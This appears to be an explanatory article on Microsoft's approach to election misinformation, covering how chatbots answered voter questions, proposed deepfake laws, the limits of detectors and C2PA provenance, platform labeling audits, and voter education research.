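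It is unclear whether Copilot still sends election questions to ordinary search. Leichtman said in 2026 that Microsoft must make sure Bing and Copilot give correct information about where to vote, when to vote and who is on the ballot, and that it works with the National Association of State Election Directors on this. His remark suggests Copilot may now answer some of these questions, but he was talking about Bing and Copilot together.

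### How chatbots did in 2026

The civil society groups asked companies to apply the rule Microsoft had adopted in 2024 to every chatbot. Under that rule, chatbots don't answer questions about voter registration or the time and place of voting, and send people to official websites instead. OpenAI and Google decided to answer these questions using better data. Both took voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials, and live results from the Associated Press.

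The most detailed test from before the midterms is the States United Democracy Center's *How Well Do AI Platforms Answer Voter Questions?* (2026). Researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but not Copilot, about registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting, candidates and vote counting, and checked their claims against official state sources.

| | September–October 2025 | January–February 2026 |
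|---|---|---|
| Responses | 497 | 402 |
| States | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT responses with a factual error | 8.2% | 0% |
| Google AI responses with a factual error | 6.9% | 0% |

The improvement is real, but the zeros overstate it slightly, especially for Google. In early February, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be wrong. In one part of the test, which used an account with a history of browsing election-skeptic sites, all 79 responses were lists of this kind. The second round also covered fewer states.

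Many of the accurate answers were incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. It did worst in Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still file. It mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its responses. Both products did much better on polling places, probably because they didn't have the voter's address and had to point to the official lookup tool.

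Other evidence is less encouraging. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of US adults expected AI-generated content to spread false information about the midterms, although such content includes much more than chatbots' answers. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and also recommending candidates.

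Anthropic (2026) used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to test whether its chatbot, Claude, searched the web when asked about the election. The test did not measure whether the answers were right.

Badanes's rule still looks right for deadlines and polling places, where a mistake can keep someone from voting and an official page has the answer. It is harder to defend for general questions about candidates and issues, because an ordinary search doesn't guarantee a reliable source for those either.

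### The laws Microsoft wanted

Microsoft's main legislative requests came from Brad Smith, who asked Congress in July 2024 for a federal law against deepfake fraud. He also wanted Congress to update the laws on sexual images of children and non-consenting adults to cover AI-generated material. Microsoft wanted a labeling requirement for AI-generated content too, according to an article on techyes.

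These are the company's positions. Badanes also likes the word "fraud", but she recommended it for explaining deepfakes to voters, not as a legal category.

The free speech objection is weakest against the fraud law, since nobody has a right to steal money with a cloned voice. It is much stronger against rules on political deepfakes, because American courts protect parody and much false political speech. The techyes article describes a hard case, a video imitating Kamala Harris's voice that Elon Musk had just shared on X. Microsoft wanted posts like his to carry a clear label, but the video's maker, Christopher Kohls, considered it parody.

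Kohls sued California over a new law against deceptive election deepfakes, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of it. The judge accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but found that the law restricted too much protected speech. He even objected to its labeling rule for parody, because a label of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Microsoft's labeling proposal might survive a challenge if the labels were small or were stored in the file's data, but then fewer viewers would notice them.

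Smith (2024) recognized the tension in his testimony that September, *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, where he listed two principles guiding the company's work. The first was free expression, and the second was protecting voters from foreign interference in cyberspace, where the constitutional problem is usually smaller.

Voluntary rules can go further than the law because the First Amendment limits only the government. Microsoft can refuse to generate a picture of a candidate even where Congress could not ban the picture. But voluntary rules also leave the decision to the companies, which can drop a rule whenever they like. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, acknowledged when he appeared with Badanes in September 2024 that "the rules are being made by the companies essentially".

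## Can detection, provenance and voter education stop deceptive media?

Badanes doesn't think any single defense can stop deepfakes. When she spoke with Daepp and Ness in late 2024, she compared the problem to computer security, where a company needs other layers of defense besides a firewall, so that an attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next. One of those layers is teaching people not to click on suspicious links.

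In an Ipsos interview, *What it will take to help people trust AI for democracy*, Badanes used spam as a model for dealing with disinformation. Spam once overwhelmed inboxes, and it still exists, but it has become manageable. She credited regulation, better filters and users who had learned to think before opening an attachment. She wants disinformation to become manageable in the same way, which is a more modest goal than stopping it.

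Layered defenses help most when they fail for different reasons, as a firewall and a well-trained employee usually do. But some defenses against deepfakes share a weakness. If a forger uses a free generator that adds no identifying marks to its output, provenance checks and platforms that rely on those marks to label content will both find nothing, leaving only detectors and the viewer's own judgment to catch the fake.

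### What a detector can tell you

Microsoft started with detectors because using AI to detect AI-generated media seemed like the obvious solution. Badanes says the company built some good ones and still has them. But she told KBKast that even an "85% accuracy rating" leaves doubt about any particular file.

When fakes are rare, a clip flagged as fake is less likely to be fake than the detector's accuracy rate suggests. In a hypothetical example, with numbers that are not Badanes's, a platform scans 10,000 clips, of which 500 are fake, using a detector that is right 85% of the time for both fake and real clips.

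| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Real clips | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |

Only 23% of the flagged clips are fake. If half of the scanned clips were fake, 85% of the flagged clips would be fake. So a detector is much more useful to a fact-checker checking suspicious videos than to a platform that scans everything.

A false alarm rate of 15% is realistic for political video. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) ran published detectors on 2,632 real clips, mostly of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures. The detectors' settings should have produced a false alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rates ranged from 10.6% to 15.1%, and from 15.9% to 25.9% on State Department footage. These mistakes could help a politician deny a genuine recording, since at least one detector may well flag it as fake.

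The researchers also built a better detector, which caught 77.9% of the AI-generated clips when set to wrongly flag 5% of the real ones. At those rates, it would flag about 390 fakes and 475 real clips in the example above, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and disputed media that had circulated on social media. The best commercial tool, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of the images correctly, compared with about 86% for calling every image fake. No commercial tool got more than 77.3% of the videos right, which is worse than the 81.5% for calling them all fake, and one tool labelled about two thirds of the fake videos real. The test left out audio, where Badanes considers fakes especially hard to detect.

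Her second objection is that detection becomes an arms race in which nobody can be sure who is ahead. Daepp explained that releasing a detector can make this worse, because a forger can run a deepfake through it, add a little random noise and try again. Detectors also go out of date even if nobody attacks them. In the test by Lin and colleagues, one detector from a finished US government research program missed more than 99% of the fake images. The researchers suspect this was partly because it had not been updated.

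Badanes told Ipsos that deepfake detection can't "ever" become reliable. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since the best tools did well on images. Ness also argued, reasonably, that imperfect detectors might deter casual forgers for an election cycle even if well-funded ones got through.

Her third objection concerns real files with small AI edits. A photograph taken after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump showed him with his fist raised, surrounded by Secret Service agents. Someone edited the agents' faces to make them smile, to support the story that the government had tried to kill him. Badanes said a detector would give a mixed result because most of the picture was real. People easily debunked the edited version because they had already seen the original.

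Ness described the reverse case, in which an AI tool takes a script, searches a library of real footage and assembles a short video to illustrate it. Every shot is genuine, so a detector has nothing synthetic to find. In both cases, knowing whether AI was involved doesn't tell a voter whether the story is true.

### How C2PA works

Badanes is more hopeful about content provenance, signed information about where a file came from and how it has changed. The main standard comes from C2PA, which grew out of an Adobe initiative and a joint project between Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, a signed record called a manifest. The process works roughly like this:

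1. A camera takes a picture, or an AI tool generates one. The device or program records facts about it, such as the time and whether AI made it.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if someone alters the picture.
3. It puts the facts and the hash into a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program records the changes and signs again.
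5. A platform or checking tool computes the hash again, verifies the signature and shows the result to the viewer.

In Badanes's example, someone makes a picture with Bing Image Creator and posts it on LinkedIn. A viewer who moves the mouse over it sees that AI generated it. Microsoft also offered campaigns, election organizations and journalists an early version of its tools for signing their own media, according to Ho in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a Microsoft article from October 2024.

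A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and that the protected parts haven't changed since it was signed, but the picture can still mislead. Someone can stage a scene, photograph it with a signing camera and post it with a false caption.

### Where C2PA fails

The most common failure is losing the manifest. Taking a screenshot, re-encoding the file or uploading it to most sites removes it. Signing is also voluntary, and many open video generators add no marks. Viewers can therefore learn very little from a missing manifest, because a voter's genuine phone video may lack one just as a deepfake does.

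The signatures themselves also have problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the standard's security and found that it doesn't require checking tools to look for revoked certificates, which their owners have canceled because they are no longer safe. In one case, Nikon revoked a camera's certificate after a photographer showed that the camera could sign an AI image. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

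In the researchers' election example, Arizona's secretary of state tried C2PA in a pilot program. An image from the pilot passed the check in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers attributed such failures partly to expired certificates. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that fails after 12 months is not much use for those records.

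Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. Badanes hopes people will one day look for its seal as they look for the lock in a browser's address bar. That would require checking tools to give consistent results, and their results currently sometimes conflict.

Provenance works better when one organization controls the whole process. Daepp described Project Providence, which Microsoft runs with the company Truepic. Its app records the time and place of a photograph, hashes the data and uploads it with the image, so a journalist can later confirm that the pixels haven't changed. People have used it in Ukraine to document war crimes. An election office could probably do something similar for its own announcements, but that wouldn't help with a clip from an unknown account.

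### Context or an "AI" label?

Badanes would rather tell people where a picture came from than label it "AI" or "not AI". She questions whether an Instagram filter needs a label just because it uses AI. She thinks the use of AI doesn't make a picture good or bad, or true or false. She wants viewers to learn who takes responsibility for the picture, and to treat the use of AI as one more piece of information.

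Research partly supports her. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI labels made people doubt true claims and believe misleading posts that had no label. Other studies in the review found that labels helped people recognize AI content and resist misinformation.

The midterm ads are harder for her approach. Republicans released the Talarico ad openly, so its origin was known. Viewers needed to know that Talarico had never filmed the video, and a plain "AI" label would come closer to making that clear. C2PA can record both an ad's origin and its use of AI, but a platform that shows only one line of text has to choose between them. For this kind of ad, the AI label seems the better choice.

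### What platforms show

Platforms depend heavily on these embedded signals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including LinkedIn, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that say they find AI content by looking for signals such as watermarks and content credentials.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well this works by making media with ten popular AI tools and uploading it to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and they commonly stripped the signals afterwards. Even if the first platform labels a file, a copy downloaded after stripping and posted elsewhere no longer carries that proof of its origin.

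The researchers also had experts examine 500 public posts on sensitive subjects. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes found, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The lower figure is unsurprising, since these posts came from ordinary users, who may have chosen tools that leave no marks.

LinkedIn wasn't in that audit, but the publication Indicator included it in another 2026 test, which covered five platforms. The platforms often failed to label images and video from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. YouTube labeled about half of the uploads and Instagram labeled 14%.

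Microsoft's own researchers reached a similar view in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), which assessed C2PA, invisible watermarking and fingerprinting. Watermarking hides a signal in the image or sound itself, while fingerprinting lets software match a file against a database of known files even after small changes. The researchers found no single method reliable and warned that relying too heavily on any one could mislead the public, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

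That supports Badanes's argument for layers, and it carries some weight because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has little reason to exaggerate its faults. But the researchers also found limits to combining the methods. The Decoder pointed out in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

### Check. Recheck. Vote.

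Badanes's team runs voter education more directly than detection or provenance. In July 2024 she announced "Check. Recheck. Vote.", a US public awareness campaign about deepfakes that told voters to verify where content came from and directed them to official election resources.

Microsoft brought the campaign back for the 2026 midterms with a different emphasis. Reppell, who runs the company's information literacy work, said the campaign now had to deal with people getting election information from chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The title of Badanes's September 15, 2026, post on Microsoft's blog, "Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI", reflects the same change.

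The three words of the slogan are now instructions for using an AI answer. A voter should check its sources, recheck by opening them and comparing them with other credible sources, and then vote using official information. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots often fail to mention the state's election website, so the last step is important.

Microsoft's *AI literacy for voters* still advises voters to check suspected deepfakes by asking where the content first appeared, looking for the original recording and seeing whether reliable news organizations report the same thing. It advises them not to share content they can't verify.

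The 2026 guide tells voters not to rely on appearance alone. This is better advice than Microsoft gave in October 2024, when Ho told readers to look for blurry figures, mismatched clothing and odd textures, among other things. Badanes said in an interview that aired in April 2025 that the old clues, such as six fingers or glassy skin, no longer worked. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether either version of the campaign changed what voters believed or shared.

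### How well people spot fakes

Experiments support the decision to stop teaching people to look for visual clues. Microsoft's Real or Not quiz asks players to tell photographs from AI images. Roca and colleagues studied the answers in 2025 and found that players were right about 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes accuracy in this and similar studies as only slightly better than guessing.

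Video is now about as difficult to judge. For *DF26* (2026), researchers asked people to judge 30 videos, half of them fake. In 232 sessions, participants identified 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes. On two older collections, they had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. The real videos were no harder to identify than before, so the drop probably comes from better fakes.

These results strengthen an objection Badanes has heard from civil society groups, that education puts too much of the burden on voters. She partly accepts it. She told Daepp and Ness that technology companies also have work to do, and she describes spam as a responsibility shared by governments, companies and employers.

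Her July 2024 post was less careful, calling voters' ability to recognize warning signs and evaluate content "the first line of defense against deepfakes". If she meant judging by eye, that is a poor defense, because viewers miss almost half of the fakes. Checking the source makes more sense, but it takes time, and a voter who sees hundreds of posts a day will check very few of them.

### The Taiwan example

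Badanes's best evidence for public education is Taiwan's election in January 2024. She told KBKast that China had targeted the election with influence operations, and that a candidate who had dropped out appeared in a deepfake endorsing someone he hadn't endorsed. Officials, civil society groups and members of the public told her that people mostly didn't believe such fakes, even good ones. She gave much of the credit to the government and civil society, which had warned voters what to expect.

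Badanes called the fake endorsement a video, but it was probably audio. In April 2024, Microsoft's threat analysts described suspected AI-generated recordings of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, who had left the race the previous November. They said YouTube had acted before the recordings reached many people. If so, this case is weak evidence that voters resisted a deepfake, because most never heard it.

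The rest of her evidence is what people in Taiwan told her, including some who had run the warnings. It doesn't show how voters would have reacted without the warnings. Taiwan also has long experience of Chinese disinformation and an unusually active civil society, so the same warnings might be less effective elsewhere.

### Warning voters in advance

There is better evidence for warnings about specific false claims. A Caltech-led team tested them on more than 4,000 registered voters before the 2024 US election. Each participant read a persuasive article promoting one of five common election myths. Some also got a short AI-written article warning them about the myth, while others got one on an unrelated subject.

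The myths reduced people's confidence in the election, and the warnings limited that loss. The effect was still measurable a week later and held for voters of both parties. Warnings written by AI alone worked as well as those written with human feedback, so an election office could produce them quickly when a new rumor appeared.

The experiment used written rumors, so it doesn't show that warnings work against a convincing video. Its warnings also named a particular claim and supplied the facts. They were more like the US intelligence agencies' public naming of foreign operations, which Badanes praised, than a general message that anything online might be fake.

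### Healthy skepticism and the liar's dividend

A general message may add to the distrust that Badanes fears and increase the liar's dividend by making genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which President Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his staff had indicated it was real. Daepp worries most about war crimes, where the same excuse can keep people from taking real evidence seriously.

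Badanes recommends "healthy skepticism". She wants people to pause when something doesn't seem right or seems "too right", meaning it fits perfectly with what they already believe about a politician. Then they should ask who published it and whether someone could have manipulated it. They should also keep some sources they trust, and provenance should help them recognize genuine material from those sources.

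The Caltech experiment offers her some support, since its warnings protected confidence in elections. The participants in *DF26* were also far from rejecting everything, even though they knew they were looking for fakes, but they called about a quarter of the real videos fake. Neither experiment shows how years of general warnings affect people's trust.

She often compares this to phishing, where training taught people to check a link before clicking. The comparison works well for a false message about a polling place, because a voter can look up the right answer on an official website. It works less well for a leaked recording of a candidate, because there may be no official original to compare it with, and the person best placed to say whether it is real may have a strong reason to lie.
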